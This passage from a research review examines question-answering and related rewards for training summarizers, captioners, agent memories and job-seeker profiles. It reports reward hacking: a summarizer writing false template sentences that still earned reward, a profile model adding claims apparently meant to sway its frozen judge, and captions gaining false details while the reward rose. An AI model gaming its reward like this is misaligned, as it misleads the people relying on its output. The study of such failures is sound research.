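With the learned weights, relevance rose from 5.82 to 6.21 and readability barely changed. Adding test articles raised relevance to 6.80, closing 62% of the gap between the baseline and the human summaries. Training on ROUGE-L alone produced text that people could hardly read. The question scores also fell, so monitoring them would have revealed the problem in this case.

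The runs with unlabeled news articles are the best evidence in favor of the method. Relevance rose by more than half a point when half of the training relied on questions about names alone. It should have fallen if those questions had made the summaries focus less on what matters. The effect depended on the texts, since social media posts made no significant difference to relevance.

Half-point differences in readability may not mean much, however. The run with validation articles scored 6.40 and the one with test articles 6.89, although both sets come from the same collection. Scialom and colleagues suggest that training on the same articles the system will summarize helps. Ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the difference.

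Raters gave the summarizer trained with equal weights 5.94 for readability, a full point below the one trained with learned weights, probably because equal weights gave ROUGE-L more influence. Yet the learned reward formula gives the two summarizers almost the same score, 136.43 with equal weights and 136.40 with learned ones.

### Why the gain says little about the generator

ROUGE is the most obvious complication. The learned formula, applied to the published scores, gives the baseline 132.9 and the summarizer with learned weights 136.4. ROUGE-L accounts for 12% of that increase and the two question scores for the rest. Imitation of human summaries may be a more serious complication, because it had half the weight for every article that came with a summary and pulled the summarizer toward what editors include.

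Scialom and colleagues also cut the articles to their first 400 tokens. *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (Arumae and Liu, 2019) reports that CNN articles average 761 words and Daily Mail articles 653, so the summarizer received little more than half of a typical article. News writers put the main points first, so a name near the top is more likely to matter than one near the end. Scialom and colleagues don't say whether they also cut the text before generating the questions. If they did, the questions could not be about marginal details further down, which makes the test easier than it would be with a long report. If they didn't, some questions were about passages the summarizer never received, and it had little chance of answering them.

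The paper also does not report how long the summaries were or how many names they contained. A longer summary can answer more questions and seem more relevant to a rater, so length alone might explain part of the gain.

Across all the runs, F1 on the blanked-out names rose by at most 1.3 points out of 100, and reader confidence by at most 2. A summarizer that had learned to cram in the article's names would probably have improved more, so a large shift toward names is unlikely in these summaries. The experiment is weak evidence about what happens under stronger training, though. The baseline's relevance was far below that of human summaries, so the summarizer may still have been in the early phase, when nearly any added fact helps.

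### Changing the blank but not the sentence

If the generator's tendencies shape the summaries, different kinds of questions should produce different summaries. Arumae and Liu compared kinds of questions in both of their studies. Their summarizers are extractive, meaning they select words or phrases from the article to form the summary. All the questions are reference-derived. In the example from *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards*, the human abstract states that the first vials of an Ebola vaccine should land in Liberia on Friday. Blanking out "Ebola" or "Liberia" gives a question about an entity, while blanking out "land" gives one about the sentence's *root*, the word on which the rest of its grammar depends, usually the main verb.

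The 2018 study trained one summarizer on entity questions and another on root questions. On CNN articles, their ROUGE-1 scores were almost the same, at 31.4 and 31.7. Raising the number of questions per article from one to five also made little difference, lowering ROUGE-2 from 11.2 to 10.8 with either kind. But the summarizers received only the first 100 words of each article and kept about 40 of them, so they had little to choose from. The two kinds of questions also overlapped, because a sentence without an entity received a root question in both versions.

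The 2019 study used the first 400 words of each article, kept about 60 of them, and added questions about subjects and objects. The table shows ROUGE-1 for each kind of question and the reader's accuracy on new questions. "Best extract" is a summary made of the article's words that also appear in the human abstract.

| Blanked-out word | ROUGE-1, CNN | ROUGE-1, Daily Mail | Reader's accuracy with no text | Reader's accuracy with best extract |
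|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 16.4 | 22.3 | – | – |
| Subject or object | 26.2 | 23.4 | 24.4% | 48.6% |
| Root | 26.7 | 26.9 | 34.9% | 44.9% |
| Named entity | 27.4 | 25.7 | 15.8% | 54.0% |

Entity questions did best on CNN and root questions on Daily Mail. The two columns are not comparable, because the Daily Mail figures count only the first 75 bytes of each summary. The jump from 16.4 in the first row to about 27 can't be attributed to the questions, because the first summarizer learned only from labels marking which words to keep, while the others were also rewarded for sharing words with the human abstract, which is nearly what ROUGE-1 measures.

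This is the closest that published work comes to varying the generator, but Arumae and Liu varied only which word was missing. Whether the blank replaces "Ebola", "land" or "Liberia", the rest of the question describes the same event, and a summary needs much the same passage to answer it. The result is therefore weak evidence that the kind of question hardly matters. If one generator produces questions about the day of a vote and another about the reason for it, a summary needs different passages to answer them. ROUGE would also be poor at detecting such a shift, since it gives a shared name the same credit as any other shared word. Neither study counted entities or verbs in the summaries.

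One way names gain influence is that a good extract helps the reader most on questions about them. It raised the reader's accuracy by 38 percentage points on entity questions, 24 on subjects and objects, and only 10 on roots (main verbs), which the reader could often guess from the rest of the sentence. In the theoretical formula, a question's influence depends on how much the summary improves the chance of a correct answer, so equal numbers of entity and root questions would give names almost four times as much influence as main verbs.

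Stored questions also let the reader memorize many of the answers. Arumae and Liu trained their reader on the same articles as the summarizer instead of using a frozen one. Without any text, the reader could answer 61% of the entity questions it had trained on, compared with 16% of new ones. Even the best extract raised its accuracy on the training questions by only 24 points, so the summarizer could earn much of the reward whatever its summary contained. Current systems try to prevent this by removing questions that a reader can answer without any text.

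The 2019 study also tested the summaries on people. Crowd workers saw an article with the summary highlighted and answered three fill-in-the-blank questions made from the human abstract. They got 62.3% right with highlights from the summarizer trained on entity questions, 53.7% with highlights from the one trained without questions, and 87.3% with the human abstract. They rated informativeness at 2.14, 1.76 and 4.23 respectively, on a scale from 1 to 5. The blanks were a random mixture of roots, subjects, objects and entities, so the gain was probably not limited to entity questions. But Arumae and Liu don't report results for each kind of blank separately, and the test used only 20 articles per summarizer.

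An example from the 2018 paper shows how a summary can contain names and still fail. The article reports that the jockey AP McCoy did not get the farewell he had hoped for at the Grand National, because Many Clouds, an outsider ridden by Leighton Aspell, won. The extracted words include the names of McCoy, the race and Aspell, but not the winning horse. Read without the article, they seem to mean that McCoy won. The summary would still help a reader fill in Aspell's name.

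### Questions checked against a human summary

*Using Question Answering Rewards to Improve Abstractive Summarization* (Gunasekara, Feigenblat and colleagues, 2021) used human summaries to discourage both omissions and additions. Its reward combines questions generated from the human summary with questions generated from the new summary. The reader answers the second kind from the human summary instead of the source. If the new summary includes a detail that the human writer left out, the reader will usually find a different answer or none, and the reward falls. In the pool example, naming Ruth Adeyemi would not raise the reward and might lower it, unless the human summary named her too.

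The human summary protects against a generator that tends to produce questions about marginal details. A reward that uses only questions derived from the source lacks this protection, so good results here are weak evidence that such a reward would work.

The questions were biased toward short answers. The generator wrote one question per sentence, and Gunasekara and colleagues discarded every answer of more than five words, because they wanted to test facts and thought that long answers did not correspond to facts. That left an average of 2.5 questions per summary for SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations, and 1.4 for XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. This filter would have discarded the reason for closing the pool, "its roof could collapse under heavy snow", because it has seven words.

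They trained three language models of the time, GPT-2, BART and PEGASUS, first by imitation and then with this reward. All three improved on both collections. BART's ROUGE-1, for instance, rose from 52.9 to 55.5 on the conversations and from 45.6 to 47.0 on the news articles.

Six researchers then compared summaries that BART and PEGASUS wrote before and after the question training, for 30 texts from each collection. In 61 of the 120 comparisons, the majority preferred the new summary for overall quality, and in 19 they preferred the old one. The other 40 showed no clear preference. The totals for factual consistency were the same. This is a clear result for a small test, but the judges also saw the human-written summary, which may have led them to favor whichever summary resembled it more.

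In the part of the evaluation that used QuestEval, BART's recall on the conversations rose from 36.0 to 41.6 and its precision from 40.9 to 43.1. QuestEval is not a very independent test, because both systems' readers were trained on versions of SQuAD, though it is held out in the sense that it generated none of the training questions. The gains in ROUGE and the researchers' judgments are stronger evidence.

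The main results include no count of names, numbers or kinds of question. The published examples suggest that training may have changed something other than names. In one chat, a woman tells her partner not to worry about dinner and promises to let him know when she gets home. Before training, BART wrote that she was not hungry and would be home soon. After training, it wrote that she did not want him to cook, would be home soon, and would tell him when she got there. The new summary contains more of what happened, but it is about twice as long, and the study set no length budget.

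### Filling in missing keywords

Only one of the five studies used no human summaries at all. Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2020), in *The Summary Loop*, blanked out keywords throughout an article, and a BERT model had to restore them with the help of the summary. Each blank works like a fill-in-the-blank question, except that the reader also sees the rest of the article. Because the surrounding text often gives the answer away, the reward subtracts what the reader achieves with an empty summary:

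$$\text{score}(D,S) = \text{acc}(D,S) - \text{acc}(D,\varnothing)$$

Here $\text{acc}(D,S)$ is the share of blanks in document $D$ that the reader fills correctly when given summary $S$, and $\varnothing$ is the empty summary. The reader restored 33% of the missing words with no summary and 73% with a human summary from CNN/Daily Mail. With the first 46 words of the article, about as many as in the human summaries, it restored 65%. The score therefore partly reflected how well the editors chose what to include.

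The generator here is a formula that selects the 15 words with the highest *tf-idf*, a measure that is high for words frequent in one article and rare in others. These words are often names, but not always. In an article about Chile's president calling off two international summits, the blanks included "paralyzed" and "protests", while "Wednesday" stayed visible. Questions made this way can therefore be about reasons, unlike questions based on named entities.

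Laban and colleagues trained a separate summarizer for each of three length budgets. For the Chilean article, the summary of up to 10 words reports that Piñera cancelled the APEC summit at Santiago. The summary of up to 24 words adds that the summit was due in November. Only the summary of up to 45 words mentions the protests that had brought the country to a standstill. The shortest summary gives the location instead of the reason for the cancellation, even though "over protests" would have taken no more room than "at Santiago" and "protests" was one of the blanks used to compute the reward. This closely matches the factory example, but it is a single article, chosen to illustrate the effect of length.

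The study also includes the most direct observation of a summarizer filling its text with names. During training, one version learned to write only sentences of the form "X talks with Y about the Z", filling the three slots with the article's keywords and entities. These sentences were often false, but they earned a small positive reward for any article. Laban and colleagues had to add a penalty. The training program kept the last 100 summaries and penalized a new one if it shared a word in the same position with more than half of them. Two other penalties dealt with repeated phrases and with sentences cut off at the length limit. In the finished models, only 2.5% of summaries triggered the penalty for fixed patterns.

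That penalty detects a repeated sentence pattern, not an excess of names, so a summarizer that packed the same names into varied sentences would avoid it. Laban and colleagues counted errors and techniques such as merging two sentences, but not kinds of content, so the number of names left in the finished summaries is unknown.

The finished summarizer with the longest budget scored 0.404 on the blanks with 47 words, while the human summaries scored 0.392 with 58.5. Its ROUGE-1 score was 37.7, below the 40.3 for copying an article's first three sentences, though those ran to 84 words. So training produced summaries that beat the human ones on the reward without being better by an independent measure, much as the search for high QuestEval scores did. The ROUGE comparison is somewhat unfair to the summarizer, since ROUGE favors summaries that use the same words as the editor. A score of 37.7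 was good at the time for a system that never saw a human summary.

One of the researchers checked 200 of the summaries without knowing which system had written them. Of these, 24% contradicted the article and 18% contained a badly formed sentence. For two systems trained on human summaries, the rates were 11% and 7% for one, and 31% and 15% for the other. One summary stated that British couples were opting for religious weddings, when the article reported that these had fallen out of favor. A reward for restoring keywords cannot detect this error because the summary contained the right keywords.

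Laban and colleagues mention that the rule for choosing blanks could be adapted to a subject. For financial documents, they suggest blanking out every number to encourage the summarizer to include numbers. They assume that a summarizer will learn to include the kinds of words the generator blanks out, and they consider this useful, but they did not test it. Changing the number of blanks between 10 and 20 made little difference to the summaries, but this change affects how many words are missing more than which kinds.

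### What recent training rewards instead

These experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. A large language model can write a fluent summary without further training, so it has less to gain from a crude reward and is better able to exploit one. No published experiments from 2025 or 2026 seem to train a document summarizer on generated questions, except those with models that update a running summary as they read, such as MaxIM. Recent work mostly uses other rewards, several of which still leave the choice of content to a fixed model.

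The nearest relative of a question generator is the topic reward of Li and colleagues. A model with 7 billion parameters lists 10 topics for each source article and 5 for the summary, and a smaller model with 0.5 billion parameters learns to make the lists match. The first half of the reward is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j} M_{ij}$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the similarity in meaning between source topic $i$ and summary topic $j$, and $n$ is the number of source topics. The second half asks the reverse, how well each summary topic matches some topic in the source. Every listed topic has the same weight, just as every question does in a simple question-answering reward, so the larger model's choice of topics takes the place of the generator's preferences. A topic such as "roof safety" is broader than a question about a date, which should reduce the pull toward small details. But a summary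 might match it without ever stating that the roof could collapse.

Li and colleagues tested the summaries for word overlap, similarity of meaning and agreement on topics. None of these measures separates names and figures from other content.

In *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) reward a summarizer with scores from UniEval, a model that rates coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and use no list of content. Their method measures each score from the lowest in the group and multiplies the four results, so a summary does badly if it is weak in any one respect. With UniEval as the only reward, ordinary GRPO made the summaries drastically shorter, whereas question-answering rewards tend to make them longer. Song and colleagues corrected the shortening by adding a reward for compressing the text about as much as human summaries do.

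On CNN/Daily Mail, the relevance score rose from 0.874 before training to 0.934 after. But the study used UniEval for both the reward and the test, and no people rated the results. It also did not count names or numbers.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use a game instead of questions in *From RLVR to RLSVR*. Five language-model players summarize the same government report, but one of them, the spy, receives a copy with a continuous fifth of the text missing. Each player then votes on which summary came from the incomplete report. Players earn reward by voting for the spy and lose reward when their own summaries attract votes. Because the program chose the spy, it can check every vote without a judge.

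Training with this game raised a 4-billion-parameter model's ROUGE-L on government reports from 30.2 to 36.7, and GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summaries to the untrained model's in 74.6% of comparisons. People judged stories from a parallel experiment on creative writing, but not the summaries. The voters, rather than a question generator, decide what belongs in a summary, and an omission is penalized only if they notice it. Wang and colleagues did not examine whether the voters favor details that prove a player has read a particular passage.

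Laban and colleagues froze the models behind their reward so that these models and the summarizer could not learn to exploit the reward together. But Wang and colleagues found that freezing limited improvement in a version of their game about mathematical problems. Accuracy on a standard test rose from 68.2% to 72.3% when the voters stayed frozen, and to 79.5% when the voters were trained too. The researchers believe that the frozen voters could no longer distinguish good work from better work. Training with a frozen question generator might reach a similar limit once the summarizer can answer nearly all the questions the generator tends to produce, though results on a mathematics test are only weak evidence for this.

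Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also revive the use of keywords in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*. They reward a model's answers to open-ended requests for containing key terms from reference answers.

*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) compares a summarizer's output before and after training. The summarizer condenses long stretches of mathematical reasoning, and its reward is high when a second model continues from the summary much as it would from the full text. After training, the summaries scored better on every quality measure in the comparison, although none of these measures was part of the reward. This is an encouraging sign that training a summarizer for one use can improve it in general. However, the measures do not distinguish between kinds of content. A length budget also did not guarantee a good selection of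 content. One variant with a length penalty kept its summaries to a median of 139 tokens, but the second model then solved far fewer problems.

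## Training experiments on captions, agent memories and user profiles

Researchers now rarely train document summarizers on generated questions, but they use similar rewards for image captions, the memories of AI agents and the profiles of job seekers. In each case a model learns to write a short text that stands in for a larger source, and the reward depends on how well a frozen model can use that text. If such rewards make a text favor whatever helps the frozen model, the same effect should appear in these experiments, which use much stronger models than the summarizers of 2018 to 2021. The experiments differ from document summarization mainly in that the source may not be text and the short text may have room for nearly everything in the source.

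### Captions that answer questions about an image

The captioning method of Xing and colleagues has the reward most similar to the one for summaries. A large vision model writes five multiple-choice questions about an image. It is prompted to write challenging questions and given two examples, one about the most accurate method in a chart and one about the color of a kayak. The program filters out questions with wrong or guessable answers and stores the rest. A text-only model then answers the stored questions from the caption, and its accuracy is the reward for the 3-billion-parameter captioner.

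The test used different questions, from eleven public benchmarks. A text-only model again answered them from the captions alone. The table gives its accuracy in percent on some of the benchmarks, using captions from the captioning model before and after training and from a model 24 times as large without this training.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
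| ChartQA (charts) | 65.6 | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 40.2 | 64.8 | 60.8 |
| MMStar (general) | 46.4 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| SEED (general) | 64.1 | 70.6 | 69.3 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 35.1 | 38.1 | 39.4 |
| Average of all eleven | 39.9 | 48.3 | 48.3 |

The captions clearly help with questions that the training generator did not write. Xing and colleagues also used them to train new vision models, which scored on average 2.0 and 2.8 points higher than models trained on two established sets of captions for the same images.

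The gains are largest for charts and infographics, where many questions are about a label or a number. This may reflect the generator's tendency to produce such questions. But charts also contain many labels and numbers that a vague caption leaves out, so anything that makes captions more detailed would help most there. Varying the generator or the type of question would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but Xing and colleagues did not do this.

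They did vary other things, and the gains hardly changed. Training on 20,000 images with one question each raised the average on five of the benchmarks from 40.6 to 48.0, and using three questions per image raised it to 48.5. Training on questions that had failed the filter gave an average only 1.1 points lower than training on those that had passed. A captioner trained only on charts and documents also got better at describing natural scenes, and one trained only on natural scenes got better at charts.

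These results suggest that the captioner mostly learned to describe everything it could see, since one question about one detail can teach a model little about which details matter. This is good news for the method, but describing everything takes space. Xing and colleagues set no length budget, and one of their sample captions describes a photograph of a couple on a bench under eleven numbered headings, two of them about the same flag. A summarizer limited to 50 words cannot respond to its reward by describing everything.

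### Adding questions about time

*CapRL++* extends the method to videos. Two models write the questions, to reduce the bias of relying on one, and a new type of question tests when something happens, such as when a man first opens a door. The reward also includes a term for well-formed timestamps in the right order.

If the generator's mix of questions shapes the captions, these captions should contain more about time. On three tests of locating events in a video, scores rose from 14.9 to 34.3, from 8.9 to 15.6 and from 7.4 to 14.2. On three general video benchmarks, they rose by only 3 to 8 points. The developers attribute the gains in locating events to the questions about time. However, a version trained on a vision model's ratings and no questions reached 27.6, 14.1 and 13.1 on the same three tests. Its gains were 65% to 84% as large, so the questions about time probably explain only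 part of the improvement.

The developers also compared captions with detailed reference descriptions. *Recall* is the percentage of the reference's details that the caption includes, and *precision* is the percentage of the caption's details that the reference supports.

| Test | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
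| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

Recall measures coverage better than the share of generated questions answered, because it is scored against a reference description. For Dream-1K, though, the reference came from Gemini-3-Flash, which also generated some of the training questions. CaReBench is more independent and scores objects and actions separately. Recall there rose by 25 points for objects and 17 for actions, so the captions covered more of both, especially objects.

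Precision fell by 7 to 11 points. The developers attribute this partly to mistakes in the longer captions and partly to true details that the references lack.

Length was a problem here too. In a run without a length reward, captions kept getting longer, and the program truncated more than 30% of them. The length reward stays at its maximum up to 2,048 tokens and falls to zero at 3,072. With it, captions became shorter and scored about the same on the benchmarks. But most clips last under 30 seconds, and 2,048 tokens is a lot of space to describe them, so the captioner rarely had to choose between mentioning an object and mentioning an action.

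### False details and a wider range of questions

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CCCaption* that rewards like the one Xing and colleagues use encourage long captions with false details. If a caption invents a paddle, for example, a question about the kayak's color won't reveal the error. They report that correctness fell markedly late in training while the reward kept rising.

The damage in finished models looks smaller. Tang and colleagues split captions into single statements and had a vision model check each one against the image. Xing and colleagues' captioner scored 66.9 on average, compared with 67.8 for the model it started from. It did worse on seven of nine sets of images, by up to 3.2 points, and better on the other two. *CapRL++* reports a different test, in which the factual accuracy of captions rose slightly after training, from 79.3 to 80.5. So there is some evidence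 that the reward leads to false details in captions, but the effect is small and depends on the test.

Tang and colleagues add a second reward for statements that the image supports, which serves the same purpose as questions derived from the summary. They trained a model with each reward alone and with both. The figures below are for OCRBench, a set of images containing text.

| Reward | Questions answered | Correctness |
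|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Questions only | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 55.3 | 83.1 |

With only the correctness reward, captions became more accurate but contained the answers to far fewer questions, probably because they left more out. With only the question reward, the captioner did slightly worse than before on both measures, though on charts it improved on both. The two rewards worked best together, and probably would for documents too.

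The same study comes closest to testing how the source of the questions affects training. Four vision models wrote questions for each image, and a program discarded those that added little variety. The untrained captioner averaged 43.3 across four benchmarks. Training on questions from a single model, written using Xing and colleagues' method, raised the average to 44.1, and training on the filtered mixture raised it to 45.9.

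Almost all of the mixture's lead came from charts (4.1 points) and infographics (3.2 points). On the two other benchmarks, it led by about 0.1 points. This suggests that what a captioner learns depends on where the questions come from. But the mixture differed from the single model's questions in variety as well as authorship, and its lead shrank to 0.2 points with only 8,000 images. Tang and colleagues did not report which kinds of detail the two sets of questions covered, or which kinds appeared in the captions.

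They also changed how often the program draws each question, favoring those the captioner currently gets right only some of the time over those that nearly all or nearly no captions answer. The questions themselves stay the same. *RubiCap* (2026) goes further and replaces questions with grading criteria that change with the captioner's weaknesses. With such a reward, a captioner that already names every object would no longer earn much by naming more of them.

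### Profiles that dwell on one source

The most direct report of a text narrowing to suit its reward comes from the job platform LinkedIn. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to write a profile of each job seeker from an average of about 5,000 tokens of input. The input came from the job seeker's own page, professional records, searches and past reactions to job advertisements. A larger frozen model then read only the new profile and a job advertisement, and predicted whether the job seeker would apply. The prediction could be checked against what the job seeker did.

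This resembles summarizing a document because the source is text and the profile must be short, at about 150 tokens, or 3% of the input. But the frozen model always answers the same question, so a fact matters only if it helps predict job applications.

The researchers tried several ways of scoring the prediction. The simplest gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another rewards the frozen model's confidence. If $y$ is 1 when the member applied and 0 otherwise, the reward is

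$$R = (2y-1)\big(\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})\big)$$

The two rewards led to different profiles. Arora and colleagues report that the confidence reward caused a "selection effect" in which profiles concentrated on members' recent activity on the site and included little from the other sources. They explain that the model favored the facts that raised confidence most and dropped those that raised it only a little.

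In their example, the member is an invented system administrator. The profile from the model trained with the simple reward mentions Windows, Linux and Azure, the jobs the member has applied for and companies of interest. The profile from the model trained with the confidence reward leaves out all three technologies and repeats in several ways that the member keeps applying for similar jobs. It ends with the claim that such jobs are extremely relevant, which adds no information about the member and seems to be there only to influence the frozen model.

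The formula helps to explain the repetition. Suppose the member applied, and the frozen model's probability for "yes" is already 0.9. Raising it to 0.99 doesn't change the simple reward, because the answer was already correct. But the confidence reward increases from 2.2 to 4.6, a larger gain than from moving the probability from 0.5 to 0.9. More evidence for the same conclusion therefore keeps increasing the confidence reward until it reaches the program's cap of 6.

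Some question-answering rewards for summaries, such as the one by Scialom and colleagues, also use reader confidence, but they use the probability itself instead of its logarithm. The same increase from 0.9 to 0.99 then adds only 0.09, so repetition should be less of a problem for them.

However, the selection effect is a qualitative observation, and the only figures that could confirm it do not. A language model judged what percentage of the input sources each profile reflected, which was 80.1% with the confidence reward and 80.7% with the simple one. This measure may be too coarse, since a profile can reflect a source in half a sentence. The judge did find the profiles from the confidence reward less accurate (84.7% against 89.5%) and much more repetitive (75% against 94% for conciseness).

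The confidence reward made the profiles vaguer instead of filling them with names and numbers, because general statements about the member's interests were enough for the frozen model to predict with high confidence. Whether a reward makes text more specific or vaguer thus depends on the frozen model's task.

Without a length limit, the profiles grew so fast that the researchers stopped that run early. Asking for two or three sentences slowed the growth but didn't end it. Penalizing every profile over 150 tokens worked. The penalty rises with the square of the excess, subtracting 0.1 at 250 tokens and 0.9 at 450. The model also learned to add a list of jobs the member might like, which can help the frozen model guess correctly but may have no basis in the input. Arora and colleagues ended this by penalizing any profile with more than one paragraph.

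The method worked well for its purpose. LinkedIn's system for predicting members' reactions to jobs scored 0.769 with profiles from the summarizer trained on the simple reward and 0.747 with 750 tokens of the raw text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leaving things out helped here because everyone involved agreed on what the profile was for.

### Memories that help to restore the past

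Zhang and colleagues use a reconstruction reward in which a frozen model restores randomly hidden blocks of an AI agent's history, whereas the Summary Loop hid keywords. Another language model then rates how much of each block the frozen model recovered and how much of its reconstruction was true.

The researchers compared this reward with a simpler one, in which a language model judges the summary as a whole. They trained both summarizers from the same 2-billion-parameter model, with the same data and length penalty. The table shows how well agents using the resulting summaries did on web searches and software repairs, and how well a model answered four kinds of questions about long chats. All scores run from 0 to 1.

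| Summaries | Web search | Software | One chat session | Several sessions | Time | Updated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Judge's rating as reward | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Reconstruction as reward | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| No summary (full history) | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

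Only agents that kept the full history did better than those using summaries from the reconstruction reward. On the chats, changing only the reward gave the summaries very different strengths. Training on the judge's ratings produced summaries that were good for questions about facts that had changed, such as a new address, but nearly useless for questions that combine several sessions. The reconstruction reward gave more even results, though scores on questions about several sessions also fell. Some of these differences may be noise, since the untrained summaries did slightly better on those questions than the full history.

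The chat results are evidence that a reward can change which questions a summary helps answer, and not just improve the summary overall. But the table's four columns sort questions by the kind of memory they need. Questions in any column could be about a name, a date or a reason, so the table can't show whether one of these displaced another in the summaries. The summarizer's instructions also tell it to preserve exact names, dates and numbers, so even if a summary were full of figures, the cause might be the instructions and not the reward.

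Agent histories resemble documents more than images do, and their summaries were short, about a tenth of the original length for web searches and a third for software. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the weight of the length penalty, the overall score on the chats fell from 0.47 to 0.38. Random blocks favor no particular kind of word, but Zhang and colleagues mention a related method, MemTrain, that trains an agent to manage its memory by restoring hidden entities. That reward favors names, much like SummaQA's.

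### Summaries that let a model carry on

The summarizer in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* condenses a model's reasoning about a math problem or puzzle. Its reward depends on how likely the summary makes eight stored continuations, which a frozen model, the solver, generated after 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

The first version of this reward had a serious flaw. The next few sentences of an argument depend mostly on the last few, so the reward strongly favored copying the end of the text and could lose earlier results that the solver would need later. The researchers corrected this by changing the weights. For each token $i$ in a continuation, let $p_{\text{full}}$, $p_{\text{end}}$ and $p_{\text{sum}}$ be its probability given the full reasoning, only the end of it, or the summary together with the last 128 tokens. The reward for one continuation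 is then

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i \min(\log p_{\text{sum}} - \log p_{\text{full}},\ 0)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \max(0,\ \log p_{\text{full}} - \log p_{\text{end}})$$

A token has weight only if the full reasoning predicts it better than its end alone does. Suppose this advantage is 0, 0.2 and 1.8 for three tokens. The third token then carries 90% of the weight, so a summary gets a good reward only by including whatever made that token predictable. The solver is still frozen, but the reward no longer favors the most convenient part of the source.

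The study also evaluates the summaries separately from the reward. For each task, a fixed program extracted items of information from the reasoning and counted how many the summary kept. It also counted items in the summary that were missing from the reasoning or contradicted it. The table gives both as percentages, before and after training.

| Task | Items kept, before | Items kept, after | False items, before | False items, after |
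|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, larger models | 22 | 27 | 29.5 | 6.8 |
| Mathematics, smaller models | 23 | 24 | 31.6 | 15.5 |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 23 | 38 | 20.7 | 6.7 |
| Sokoban (moving boxes) | 53 | 59 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Futoshiki (number grids) | 33 | 57 | 12.3 | 2.4 |

The trained summaries kept more information and invented less on every task, without being longer. Both summarizers had a limit of 512 tokens, and the untrained one hit it far more often. Part of the improvement may come from finishing within the limit, but that doesn't seem to explain all of it. When the researchers gave an untrained summarizer more room and asked it for fewer words, the share of summaries that were cut off halved, but the solver did no better on competition problems.

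The program counts all items equally, so it measures how much a summary keeps but not whether it keeps the most important items. A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to measuring a change in content. The solver had to work through 64 multiplication problems in order, and a summary of at most 128 tokens regularly replaced its earlier work. With the same instructions and token limit, the share of summaries that stated which problems were already done rose from 51.8% before training to 90.0% after. The share of correct answers rose from 72.9% to 82.2%.

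In this experiment, training a summarizer to meet a frozen model's needs measurably changed what it wrote about. The change was an improvement, because a solver that has lost track of its progress needs to know which problems remain. The experiment does not show what the summaries left out to make room for this information.

### What each reward treats as important

The rewards differ most in how they give weight to a piece of information:

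| Study | What gives a piece of information weight | Length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | how often one model asks about it | none |
| *CapRL++* | how often two models ask about it, with extra questions about time | reward falls above 2,048 tokens |
| Tang and colleagues | how often four models ask about it, and whether captions differ on it | none |
| Arora and colleagues | how much it changes a prediction about job applications | penalty above 150 tokens |
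| Zhang and colleagues | how much of the history it takes up | charge for every token |
| *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* | how much the next steps depend on it | 512 tokens |

No experiment in the table combines generated questions with a tight space limit, and a summarizer that has to fit a long report into a paragraph would face both. Only the three captioning studies use generated questions, and they allow so much space that the weights hardly matter. The other three studies have tight limits.

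People who build profiles and memories know what the text is for, and they can check whether the member applied or the agent finished its task. Most document summaries lack this advantage. When a news article has many kinds of readers, no later event shows what its summary should have included, so the generator's choice of questions has to substitute for a known purpose.

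## Testing for coverage, and changing the questions

A fairly small experiment could separate coverage from the generator's preferences. Researchers would train copies of one summarizer on questions from different generators, then test each copy on questions from generators not used in its training. No published study seems to have done this for summaries, but work on related problems shows what the test would need and which changes to the questions are worth trying.

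### A test with several generators

All the copies start from the same model and train on the same documents, with the same reader and length budget. Only the frozen generator differs. One generator might produce questions about names, dates and figures, and another only questions about why and how.

The reader has to stay the same because changing only the grading model can change the outcome. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained models to give medical answers using five judges, all applying the same criteria. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on a test where the untrained model scored 0.257. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports comparable results from three judges, but one rewarded longer answers.

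Summaries from different summarizers should also have the same average length when the researchers score them, since longer summaries will probably answer more questions of every kind. A shared limit of 50 words is not enough, because one summarizer might use 49 words and another 35.

After training, every generator writes questions about new documents, and the reader answers them from every copy's summaries. The researchers also check how many of the facts that people ranked as important appear in each summary. They should split results for mixed sets of questions by question type, because an average can hide a gain on dates and a loss on reasons. A program also counts the names and numbers per 100 words. This count is the only one of these measures that can show whether a summarizer improved on questions about names by including more names or by choosing better ones.

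One more copy should train directly on the human-ranked facts. If this copy also fails to improve on them, the problem is the model or the training, not the questions. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) used such a control for models trained to solve problems with a judge's verdicts as the reward. When the reward came from the correct answers instead, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the judge had kept it from improving before. The smaller model showed no detectable gain under either reward, so the judge couldn't be blamed for its failure.

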